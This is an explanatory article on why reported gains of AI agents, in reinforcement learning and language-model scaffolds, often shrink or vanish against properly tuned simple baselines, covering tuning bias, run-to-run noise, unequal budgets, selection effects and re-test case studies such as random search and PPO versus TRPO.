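# How often claimed agent improvements vanish against tuned simple heuristics

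## What does it mean for an agent's improvement to vanish?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses a sequence of actions towards a goal, such as a program that plays a game, restocks a warehouse or repairs faulty code. To show that a new agent or training method is an improvement, researchers usually compare its score with that of an older or simpler method on the same tasks. The comparison is reliable only if they set up the older method carefully. In one well-known case, a series of papers redesigned a standard type of neural network and reported better scores than the original. Another team then tuned the original properly, and it scored highest, though its design had hardly changed since 1997. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, use the case to illustrate a common failure among researchers in the field to identify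 where their gains come from.

### Terms

The word "agent" has no widely accepted definition, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) points out, and the broad sense above covers two different kinds of system. In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that uses trial and error to learn a policy from rewards. A policy is a rule that maps what the agent observes to an action. The other kind of agent is a language model inside a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code around the model. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) describes the most basic version as a loop: the software sends the model a prompt, carries out the action the model proposes, records the result, and repeats. "Harness" is a common synonym for "scaffold". Some authors use "scaffold" only for what exists before a run and "harness" for the software that executes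 the run, but the two phases overlap in practice.

A score therefore measures a model and its scaffold together. Gertler and colleagues cite a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 solved 2% of 50 programming tasks in one scaffold and 12% in another, a sixfold difference that amounts to five tasks.

A heuristic is a simple rule or search procedure, written by people, that gives good but not provably best decisions. For example, a shopkeeper might reorder whenever stock falls below 20 boxes and order enough to reach 100. This rule has two settings, called hyperparameters, and 20 and 100 may not be good values for them. Tuning means trying several values and keeping the best.

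Suppose someone trains a neural network to place the orders and uses the shopkeeper's rule as the baseline. If the rule's numbers, 20 and 100, were guesses, and 35 and 80 would have cut costs by a tenth, the baseline is weak, meaning it performs worse than the same rule would if someone chose, tuned and ran it properly. McGreivy and Hakim (2024) say in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* that a fair comparison neither overestimates nor underestimates either method.

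Even with fixed settings, a method's results vary from run to run. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in one run. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) attribute the variation to the agent's random starting point and the stream of experience it encounters. They compare an agent to a single laboratory rat, a method with fixed settings to a subspecies, and a method with its settings left open to a species. In these terms, running one configuration of a baseline on three seeds tests three rats of one subspecies, but papers that do this often draw conclusions about the species, which includes the baseline's other configurations.

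Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) found in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* that the settings that look best can depend strongly on the seed used for tuning. They therefore recommend tuning on one set of seeds and reporting scores on another.

In a matched comparison, both methods get the same model, information, budget and scoring. The budget's unit has to be specified because the scarce resource differs from task to task. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) matched methods on dollars spent for improving mathematical bounds, number of candidates tested for designing scaffolds, and hours elapsed for machine learning competitions. Methods that match on one of these measures can differ widely on another. At the same $20 per mathematical problem, the simple baselines finished in one to three hours, while ShinkaEvolve,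 a more elaborate system, took about ten hours.

Papers also measure simplicity in different ways. Gideoni and colleagues count settings and code. ShinkaEvolve, which has language models rewrite programs over many generations, has tens of settings. One of their baselines has no settings and keeps the best of many programs drawn independently from a language model. The other has three settings and shows the model some of its earlier programs. Each baseline fits in a single file. Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, limited computing instead. They had a language model write baselines for published prediction tasks using no pretrained networks, only ordinary processors, and at most 30 minutes. The model could still train neural networks within those limits, and often did. So a baseline may be simple because it is short, because it has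 nothing to adjust or because it is cheap to run, and a baseline that is simple in one of these ways may not be in another. For example, asking a large model the same question a hundred times takes a few lines of code but costs a lot of money.

### Three outcomes of a re-test

When someone repeats a comparison with a stronger baseline, the reported gain can vanish (the baseline equals or beats the new method), shrink (the baseline closes part of the gap) or survive (the gap stands). McGreivy and Hakim give examples of the first two from outside agent research, in re-tests of neural networks that solve the equations of fluid flow. One network was reported to be 24 times as fast as a standard solver, but it was ten times slower than a better-chosen standard solver, so the gain vanished. Another network's advantage shrank from 1,000 times faster to 7 times faster, which is still useful.

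A fraction puts the outcomes on one scale:

share recovered = (stronger baseline − original baseline) ÷ (new method − original baseline)

A share of 1 or more means the gain has vanished, a share between 0 and 1 means it has shrunk, and a share near 0 means it has survived. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) examines "agent evolution", in which a language model repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompts, notes or scaffold and the software keeps the versions that score higher. Across 27 pairings of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, adding one sentence of instructions to the original agent recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

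Such a fraction depends heavily on its zero point. Ellington and colleagues use the same formula but measure from a trivial predictor, such as one that always guesses the most common answer. This makes very different tasks comparable, but it also makes high shares easier to reach. A baseline can cover nine tenths of the distance from the trivial predictor's score to the agent's and still miss the last tenth, which may be the whole improvement that a paper reports.

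A method's improvement can vanish on one kind of task and hold on another, so each outcome applies only to a method on a particular kind of task. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic rewriting of scaffolds with giving the original agent more attempts, at matched budgets. The gain from rewriting vanished on a set of 89 command-line tasks. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, a version that adapted the scaffold to each game beat the extra attempts by 80%.

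### Three claims in one number

"Our agent solves 62% of the tasks, 12 points more than the baseline" contains three claims: that the system does well, that it does well because of the new method, and that the method is worth its cost. Readers tend to accept or reject all three together, though each needs its own evidence.

Patterson and colleagues make a related distinction between demonstrations, which show that an engineered system can do something impressive, and scientific studies, which try to find out why. Both are legitimate, but treating one as the other causes problems. Gideoni and colleagues apply this point to AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that has found new mathematical results by evolving programs. If it finds a better way to pack circles into a square, the result is valuable regardless of how it was found. But the result doesn't show that AlphaEvolve searches well,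 because a simpler search might have found the same packing for the same money.

A new method produces its own score, but a stronger baseline can refute the idea that the score depended on the method's novelty. The usual internal check is an ablation, in which researchers remove one component of their system and see whether the score drops. A drop shows that the component helps inside that system, but not whether a much simpler system, without any of the components, would have done as well.

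The value of an improvement depends partly on its cost. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argues that because agents can cost far more than a single model call, a ranking that ignores cost rewards people for building extremely expensive agents to reach the top. It proposes plotting accuracy against cost. A real two-point gain may not justify tripling the bill, and a method that has lost its accuracy advantage may still be the better choice if it is cheaper to run.

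A single experiment can support a claim about performance without supporting claims about cause or value. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three widely used programming scaffolds. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 93% and 95% of 391 tasks in all three, so its high performance was real. No scaffold led consistently across the seven models, which undercuts any general claim that one of them causes better results. The difference in cost also depended on the model. The most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, and three to four times as much with another. A stronger baseline can defeat claims about cause and value, but it would not change the share of tasks the agent solved.

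### A reported gain as a sum

A reported gain has four parts:

reported gain = true effect of the method + baseline's shortfall + difference in budget or information + chance

This is bookkeeping rather than theory, and it holds by definition. Write N and B for the published scores of the new method and the baseline, and n and b for the averages that the same two set-ups would reach over very many runs. Write b₁ for the baseline's average once someone has tuned it, and b₂ for its average once it is tuned and also has the new method's budget and information. Then

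N − B = (n − b₂) + (b₁ − b) + (b₂ − b₁) + [(N − n) − (B − b)]

with the terms in the same order as above. Everything in the middle cancels.

Take an invented agent that scores 62% against a baseline's 50%. A sceptical team repeats the test, changing one thing at a time.

| Step | Baseline | New agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 50 | 62 | 12 |
| Tune the baseline's settings | 55 | 62 | 7 |
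| Allow the baseline as many model calls as the agent | 58 | 62 | 4 |
| Average both over many seeds | 58 | 60 | 2 |

Of the 12 points, 5 came from leaving the baseline untuned, 3 from extra model calls, and 2 from a lucky run of the new agent. That leaves a gain of 2 points from the method itself, although the agent still solves 60% of the tasks.

The split between tuning and budget depends partly on the order of the steps. Settings that work well with a small budget may work poorly with a large one, so a team that equalised the number of calls first might credit 4 points to budget and 4 to tuning. The total would still be 8 points, leaving 2 for the method.

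Researchers have isolated each of the unwanted terms in practice. For the baseline's shortfall, *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that speed up the software behind language models, describes a small program that ran 10.6 times faster than a naive starting version and 2.03 times faster than a sensible one. Speed-ups multiply rather than add, so the 10.6 splits into a factor of about 5.2 from the naive starting version and a factor of 2.03 from the search.

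Gideoni and colleagues tested the effect of information by running ShinkaEvolve on a circle-packing problem with and without expert hints in the prompt. It matched its earlier published result in three of three runs with the hints and in one of three without them. If a rival method had received the plainer prompt, the effect of the hints would have been mistaken for a better search. To test the effect of budget on language-model agents that work out value-added tax, *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026) proposes giving a tuned single agent as much text to process as the multi-part system gets, then measuring how much of the accuracy gap remains.

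The effect of chance can also be measured by comparing a system with itself. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an unchanged model twice on the same 200 mathematics problems, taking the model's single most likely answer each time. It appeared to have learned 6 problems and forgotten 9. Zeng and colleagues estimated the size of the effect for evolved agents. They treat an observed score as the agent's true quality plus noise, and they add the variation between separate runs of the same evolution method, since each run ends with a different agent. On the four benchmarks they measured, the score of a method run once and scored once typically had a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.1 points. The gap between two such scores has a standard deviation √2 times as large, or roughly 2.4 to 5.8 points. In the nine papers they surveyed, the median lead of a new method over its strongest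 competitor was 3.4 points.

By that measure, the 2 points left in the invented example are hard to distinguish from zero. If each method's single-run standard deviation were 3 points, a team using Zeng and colleagues' formula would need about 35 runs of each method to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Few teams have the resources for that many runs, so a re-test often ends with a gap that could be a small real effect or no effect.

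The terms can also be negative. A re-tester who tunes the baseline on the test tasks, or gives it more attempts than the new method had, will make a real gain look smaller. A re-test can also stop too early. In the table, a team that only tuned the baseline would have reported a gap of 7 points, more than three times the method's true effect.

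## How can a fair-looking comparison show a gain that is not there?

A team can test two methods on the same benchmark, publish its code, report every number accurately and still announce a gain that does not exist. Usually one method had an advantage that isn't visible in the final scores, or the test was too small to distinguish the methods. The examples below use invented numbers to illustrate how large each effect can be.

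### Unequal tuning

Suppose a team tries 50 settings of its new method and one setting of the baseline, and all 51 settings are equally good. The scores still vary from run to run. The team reports the highest of its 50 scores and compares it with the baseline's single score.

If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of n lies on average E(n) standard deviations above the mean, where

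E(n) = n ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the density of the standard normal distribution at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The integral covers the case in which one particular draw lands at x and the other n − 1 fall below it. The factor n is there because any of the draws could be the highest. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) gives a few lines of code for the distance between the highest and lowest draws, which is twice E(n). With a run-to-run standard deviation of 2 points, the advantage looks like this:

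| Settings tried | E(n) | Expected advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 |

The first few tries matter most. Ten settings against one is worth 3.1 points, but a hundred against ten is worth only 1.9.

An advantage that comes from lucky seeds disappears when someone runs the winning setting again with new ones. But some settings really are better than others, and then the winner keeps most of its lead, even though the baseline might have gained just as much from the same search. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, trained policies on 114 sets of recorded behaviour with ten algorithms. Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of the pairings of algorithm and dataset. A single bad setting can ruin a baseline. Henderson,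 Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop with PPO, a widely used algorithm. PPO scored 2,790 with a small policy network and 61 with a larger one.

Giving both methods the same number of tuning tries helps, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment. *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023) sets a limit of 20 tries per task and requires five repeats of the whole search, scored by the median, so one lucky search has little effect on the result. Omi and colleagues found that 25 to 50 tries captured most of the improvement in robot-control tasks, although the ranking of the algorithms took more tries to settle. Even with equal tries, the new method's developers may have spent months adjusting it before the official search began, or they may have searched a range that misses the baseline's good values.

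*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposes reporting the expected best score for every number of tries, which researchers can calculate from a search they have already run. If the B scores in order are v₁ to v_B, the expected best of n random picks, with repeats allowed, is

Σ vᵢ [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

Suppose a method's four settings score 50, 52, 54 and 60. If users pick settings at random, with repeats allowed, their best score averages 54 after one try, 56 after two and about 58 after four. A rival that scores 57 would beat that average after two tries but not after four. Readers therefore need to know how many tries each score took, and *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance* (2018) notes that this number is usually not reported.

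### Few questions and few runs

If an agent answers a share p of all possible questions correctly, its score on a test of n questions will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. For 30 questions and an accuracy of 30%, this is √(0.3 × 0.7/30) = 0.084, or 8.4 points, so a 95% interval runs from about 14% to 46%. If two such agents take separate tests of this size, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 12 points. Tests this small are common. AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers use to test language models, has 30 questions a year, and *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) points out that a single question moves the score by 3.3 points.

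The 8.4-point standard error reflects luck both in which questions are on the test and in how the agent happens to answer them on a given run. Suppose the agent has a 10% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of the test and a 50% chance in the other half. Its average is still 30%, and the 0.21 under the square root (0.3 × 0.7) splits into 0.17 for luck in answering and 0.04 for luck in the choice of questions. Averaging ten runs divides the 0.17 by ten but doesn't change the 0.04, so the standard error falls from 8.4 to 4.4 points. More runs can't bring it below 3.7 points, but more questions can. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests like AIME.

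Ten runs of the same 30 questions produce 300 answers, but treating them as answers to 300 different questions would give a standard error of 2.6 points, about 40% too small. A clustered standard error corrects this by treating all the answers to one question as a single unit. Software such as *evalci* (2026) addresses the problem, which seems to be widespread. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models understate their standard errors by 40 to 60%.

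*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends giving both agents the same questions and analysing the difference on each one, which can make a comparison much more precise without adding questions. Suppose two agents each solve about half of 200 questions, and their results differ on only 20. The new agent alone solves 14 of those and the baseline alone solves the other 6, so the new agent leads by 4 percentage points. The standard error of that lead is 5 points if researchers ignore the pairing and 2.2 points if they use it. Without pairing, they would need about five times as many questions to get the same precision. Even with pairing, the lead is just short of significant at the usual 5% level.

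The number of runs each method needs follows from the run-to-run standard deviation σ and the true difference δ:

runs ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)² σ²/δ² ≈ 16 σ²/δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured σ by running twelve combinations of model, scaffold and sampling temperature ten times each on 500 programming tasks. At the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 runs of each agent, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36.

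With few runs, the worse method often wins. If the better method's true lead is δ and scores vary between runs with standard deviation σ, the chance of this with r runs of each is Φ(−(δ/σ)√(r/2)). For a lead of 2 points and a σ of 3, that is 32% with one run each, 21% with three and 7% with ten. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. When they compared pairings on three runs each, the weaker one led 28 to 44% of the time.

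### Unequal budgets

Many agent designs try a task several times, while their baseline tries once. If a checker can recognise a correct solution, as a set of software tests can, then k independent tries succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

where p is the chance for a single try. With p = 0.4 and k = 5, this is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. A design that did nothing except retry would appear to improve on its baseline by 52 points.

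That formula applies to one task at a time. Using a benchmark's average success rate in it gives too high a figure when success rates differ between tasks. For example, if an agent always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest, five tries still solve 40%. One agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of tasks per try. The formula gives 88% for five tries, but the actual figure was 52.9%. They calculated the actual figure by averaging, over all tasks, the chance that k runs picked at random include at least one success. For a task with c successes in m recorded runs, that chance is 1 − C(m − c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

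Without a checker, an agent can use majority voting, giving the most common of its k answers. This gains less than using a checker because one correct answer is not enough. The correct answer has to appear more often than any wrong one, so accuracy depends on how the errors are distributed. With p = 0.4 and k = 5, the vote is right about 71% of the time if every wrong answer is different, counting ties as random picks. If all the wrong answers agree, as they would on a yes-or-no question, it is right only 32% of the time, which is worse than the 40% for a single try. More votes make the outcome more certain but not necessarily more accurate, since the vote settles on whatever answer the model gives most often.

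If a new design relies on a checker, its baseline should be repeated sampling with the same checker. If it has no checker, the baseline should be a majority vote. This rule doesn't cover checkers that use the benchmark's hidden answers, because no user would have one. Even a small difference in the number of tries can affect a comparison. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, keeping the best of three attempts that obeyed the task's rules raised the median quality score by 0.0081, while the averages of all six pairings were within 0.0095 of each other. Giving one pairing three tries and the others one could therefore have put almost any of them first.

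### Unequal prompts and faulty code

Researchers who develop an agent see its mistakes and write instructions to prevent them. Suppose two agents each fail 40 of 100 tasks, and misreading dates causes 30 of the first agent's failures but only 5 of the second's. Adding a sentence about date formats to the first agent's prompt could give it a 30-point lead. Adding the sentence to both prompts would still leave a 25-point lead, because the instruction addresses the first agent's weakness.

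Gideoni and colleagues found that the expert hints that helped ShinkaEvolve pack circles made both of their simple baselines perform slightly worse than a plain prompt did. In their main comparisons, they gave every method the same minimal prompt. Spending equal effort on a separate prompt for each method would be closer to how people would use the methods, but harder to verify.

Bugs in a baseline's code have a similar effect. If a baseline answers 60% of questions correctly, but the scoring program rejects a tenth of its correct answers because they include units, it scores 54%. Researchers are likely to look for a bug when their own method does badly, but they have less reason to suspect one when a rival method does. Even without an obvious bug, versions of the same algorithm can perform very differently. Henderson and colleagues ran three published implementations of TRPO, another reinforcement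 learning algorithm, on a simulated running robot with the same network size, and the average scores were 1,939, 834 and 205.

Before comparing anything with a baseline, it helps to run its developers' original code or at least reproduce their published score. When CQL, an established algorithm, came last in their robot-control tests, Omi and colleagues ran the original code. It performed about as well as their own version, so a simple programming error probably didn't cause the poor result. Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper is riskier. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran identical models on five computing clusters, one model's AIME score varied by up to 8 points.

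### Choosing the winner by a noisy score

In agent evolution, the software picks the candidate with the highest score on a validation set. Suppose there are 50 candidates, all with a true accuracy of 40%, and the validation set has 90 questions. The standard error of each score is 5.2 points, so by the table of expected maxima the winner should score about 52%. On new questions, its accuracy will fall back to 40%.

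If the candidates differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. The real share is τ²/(τ² + σ²), where τ is the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates and σ is the standard error of a score. With τ = 2 points and σ = 5.2 points, that share is 13%, so only 1.6 points of the winner's 12.5-point lead over the average candidate on the validation set are real.

A larger validation set would help, but scoring every candidate on it takes a lot of computation. Gideoni and colleagues recommend an evaluation cascade, in which a short first round removes the weak candidates and only the best ones get a longer test. Scoring all 50 candidates on 900 questions would take 45,000 answers and give the winner an expected real lead of 3.5 points. Scoring them on 90 questions and then re-scoring the top ten on 900 takes 13,500 answers and keeps most of that lead. The reported score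 should come from a third set of questions, because choosing the winner in the second round inflates its score again.

Publication selects winners in the same way. Suppose 100 teams each test a method that has no effect. The standard error of each measured gap is 4 points, and only teams with a lead of at least 4 points publish. About 16 papers appear, with an average reported gain of 6.1 points. If every team had used ten times as many questions, the standard error would be 1.3 points and probably no papers would appear. Small tests therefore produce more and larger false gains.

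Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, looked at studies that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders. Studies with smaller samples reported higher accuracy, even though more data should make a model better. They modeled the published scores, assuming that noise and overfitting shrink as samples grow and that results below a threshold stay unpublished, and then estimated the accuracy that very large samples would allow. For diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, the estimate was 88%, and a later study with a very large sample reported 91%, within the margin of error. For autism, the estimate was 87%, but a later large study reached only 75%, well outside the margin. Such corrections are rough, and a new test is better evidence than a correction.

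A single team can create the same bias by choosing which tasks to report. When Omi and colleagues drew random subsets of 10 to 15 from their 57 robot-control datasets, the winning algorithm differed from the overall winner 21 to 25% of the time. Someone who searched for a favourable subset could find one much more often than these random draws did. Choosing the tasks in advance prevents this. Researchers who test many differences also need a stricter threshold, since 20 comparisons between equal methods have a 64% chance of producing at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. Holm's correction, a common choice, requires the smallest of the 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

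### Statistical tools for re-tests

Statistical methods can account for chance, but they can't correct for an untuned baseline or an unequal budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends tools for handling chance that work with only a handful of runs, and uses them to re-analyse published results on Atari games.

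**Bootstrap confidence intervals** show how much a score might change if someone repeated the experiment. If an agent has ten runs on each of 26 games, a computer randomly picks ten of those runs for each game, allowing repeats, and recalculates the overall score. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Agarwal and colleagues found that this works well with ten runs per game, but that the intervals are too narrow with three. Overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods are equal, so it is better to calculate an interval for the gap itself. If one method scores 50 and the other 53, each give or take 2 points, the intervals overlap, but the gap is 3 points give or take 2.8, which excludes zero.

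**The interquartile mean** is the average of the middle half of the scores, after removing the top and bottom quarters. Suppose an agent scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9, 1.1 and 12.4 on eight games, where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. The ordinary mean is 2.0, mostly because of the last game, and the interquartile mean is 0.55. Doubling the score on the last game alone would raise the ordinary mean to 3.55 and leave the interquartile mean unchanged. But a real breakthrough on the hardest few games could also leave the interquartile mean unchanged.

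**The probability of improvement** is the chance that a run of the new method beats a run of the old one on a randomly chosen task, with ties counting as half. If the new method scores 60, 61 and 64 on a task and the old one scores 58, 62 and 63, the new one wins five of the nine possible pairings, or 56%. This measure and the average can rank methods differently. In an example by Gideoni and colleagues, one scaffold always scores 20%, while another scores 12% nine times out of ten and 100% the tenth time. The second scaffold has the higher average, 20.8%, but loses 90% of the pairings. The probability of improvement also ignores the size of a gain. A method that always wins gets 100% whether it wins by one point or fifty, so the average gap should be reported too.

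## Did deep reinforcement learning's gains in games and simulated robots survive re-testing?

In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts it so that actions followed by more reward become more likely. After thousands or millions of attempts, the network may play a video game well or make a simulated robot walk. Most re-tests have used either Atari 2600 games or simple robots simulated in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In the Atari games, the agent sees the screen and presses buttons. In MuJoCo, it receives measurements such as joint angles and decides how hard to drive each joint. The MuJoCo robots include the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, the four-legged Ant, the running HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Humanoid.

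Researchers did most of this re-testing between 2017 and 2021, when new algorithms were appearing quickly and many papers compared them on a few runs.

### Luck and the choice of task

Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO on HalfCheetah ten times, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test gave p = 0.0016. But ten runs can be split this way in 126 ways, and the most lopsided split will always look striking. The example therefore shows that luck can produce such a gap, but not that it often does.

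The choice of task mattered at least as much. On HalfCheetah, the algorithm DDPG averaged 5,037 and TRPO averaged 1,255, so a paper that reported only that task would have made DDPG look four times as good as TRPO. On Hopper, TRPO did better, averaging 2,965 to DDPG's 1,632. Some scores were also hard to interpret. A Swimmer that curls up and flails without swimming earns about 130, more than PPO's average of 107 on that task.

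Even a single trained agent's performance can be hard to sum up in one number. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained three algorithms on five Atari games with ten seeds each, and had every trained agent play 100 games. On Q\*bert, agents trained with the A2C algorithm averaged 2,425 points, but few of their games ended near that score because the results clustered around one lower and one higher value.

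### Random search over linear policies

Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, set out to find the simplest method that could solve the MuJoCo walking tasks. Their policy has no neural network. It multiplies the list of measurements by a table of numbers, M, so each action is a weighted sum of the measurements. Hopper has 11 measurements and 3 joints, so its table holds only 33 numbers. Training works as follows:

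1. Set every number in M to zero.
2. Draw N random tables of the same size, δ₁ to δ_N, with entries from a standard normal distribution.
3. For each δₖ, run one attempt with M + νδₖ and one with M − νδₖ, where ν is a small number, and record the total rewards rₖ⁺ and rₖ⁻.
4. Keep the b tables whose better attempt earned the most.
5. Update M with the formula below, and go back to step 2.

M ← M + (α/(bσ)) Σ (rₖ⁺ − rₖ⁻) δₖ

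The sum covers the b tables from step 4, σ is the standard deviation of their 2b rewards, and α sets the size of the update. If adding δₖ gave a higher reward than subtracting it, M moves in the direction of δₖ, and a larger difference moves it further.

Suppose M is a single number and N and b are both 2. The first random number is 1, and adding it to M gives a reward of 110, while subtracting it gives 90. The second is −0.5, and adding it gives 96, while subtracting it gives 104. In both pairs, the larger M gets the higher reward. The sum is 20 × 1 + (−8) × (−0.5) = 24 and σ is 7.6, so with α = 0.02, M rises by about 0.03.

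Dividing by σ matters because rewards vary more as training goes on. Without this division, the steps on Humanoid after 300 rounds would have been a thousand times larger than at the start. The full version of the method also rescales each measurement by its running average and spread, so that a measurement ranging from 90 to 100 doesn't outweigh one ranging from −1 to 1. The method failed on Humanoid without this rescaling.

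The next table compares random search with PPO and SAC, a newer algorithm at the time. Each figure is the highest average reward reached within the given number of simulator steps.

| Task | Simulator steps | Random search | Deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 million | 361 | 110 (PPO) |
| Hopper | 1 million | 3,047 | 2,300 (PPO) |
| HalfCheetah | 1 million | 2,345 | 1,900 (PPO) |
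| Walker2d | 1 million | 894 | 3,500 (PPO) |
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | 3,000 (SAC) |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | 3,500 (SAC) |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | 11,500 (SAC) |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | 2,500 (SAC) |

Random search leads in five of the eight rows. It learned Walker2d slowly, and SAC scored more than twice as much on HalfCheetah.

Random search's clearest advantage was that it needed less computation. To reach a reward of 6,000 on Humanoid, it took a median of 21 minutes on 48 processors, or about 16 processor-hours. The fastest earlier method, Evolution Strategies, took 10 minutes on 1,440 processors, or 240 processor-hours, 15 times as much. Evolution Strategies also perturbs a policy at random, but its policy is a neural network and its update rule is more complicated.

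Because training took so little compute, Mania and colleagues could run 100 seeds per task. About 70% of the runs succeeded on each task except Walker2d, where only 20% did. Some Humanoids learned to hop on one leg or walk backwards. On the 48-processor machine, the fastest tenth of the Humanoid runs reached a reward of 6,000 in 10 minutes or less, and the slowest quarter took more than 45 minutes.

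The comparison was not fully matched. The rivals' scores came from earlier papers, and Mania and colleagues read many of them off graphs. They also chose their settings on the same three seeds they used for the scores in the table. Humanoid earns 5 points for every time step it stays upright, so standing still for 1,000 time steps earns almost 5,000. Random search tended to get stuck standing still, so they removed this bonus for training and restored it for scoring. The rivals might have gained from the same change. (The bonus also casts doubt on an earlier paper's target of 2,500 for Humanoid, which an agent can reach by standing still.) These advantages could account for some of the narrower leads, but probably not for a 15-fold reduction in computation.

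Random search can itself be a weak choice. Mania and colleagues tested it on the textbook problem of keeping a small unstable system steady with little control effort. Random search needed orders of magnitude more data than a classical method that first estimates the system's equations and then calculates the controller.

*An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* (Raffin and colleagues, 2023) tested an even simpler policy, which drives each joint with an oscillator and ignores the sensors. It performed respectably on five walking tasks with a tiny fraction of the usual number of parameters, and sensor faults hurt the deep learning agents more. Deep reinforcement learning still scored higher, but much of what looked like learned skill on these tasks needs no sensor feedback.

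### Gains that came from details of the code

PPO became one of the field's standard algorithms partly because it scored higher than its predecessor, TRPO. Both try to stop the policy from changing too much in one update. TRPO does this with an explicit limit, which is expensive to compute. PPO instead maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, A is how much better the action turned out than expected, and clip keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a successful action earns no further credit once it has become 20% more likely.

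The usual PPO program also contains features that the PPO paper barely mentions. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) list nine in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, such as rescaling the rewards and lowering the learning rate over time. Most would work equally well in TRPO, so they added them to TRPO and removed them from PPO. They trained at least 80 agents for every average. The last column below applies the share-recovered formula to their results, with plain TRPO as the original baseline.

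| Task | TRPO | TRPO with code details | PPO | Share of PPO's lead recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 3,292 | 52% |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,513 | 90% |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 806 | 202% |

When TRPO was given PPO's implementation details, PPO's lead shrank on Walker2d and Hopper and reversed on Humanoid. The reversal may be partly due to tuning, because Engstrom and colleagues searched for the best combination of details for TRPO but gave PPO its standard set. Removing the details from PPO instead avoids that problem, and reduces its lead over plain TRPO from 501 points to −56 on Walker2d, from 470 to 99 on Hopper, and from 220 to 88 on Humanoid. Of the remaining leads, only the one on Humanoid is clearly larger than chance would produce.

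A much larger experiment had results more favourable to PPO, with evidence that part of its gain comes from its central idea. Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, built one program with more than 50 adjustable design choices and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo tasks. One rarely mentioned choice, starting the policy network's last layer with much smaller weights, raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. But when they varied only the formula that the policy maximises and a few related settings, PPO's formula came first on four of the five tasks and was among the best on the fifth. With the best settings for each formula, PPO's still came first on Ant and Humanoid, the two hardest tasks. However, the other design choices stayed close to PPO's usual values, which may have favoured it, and the comparison did not include TRPO.

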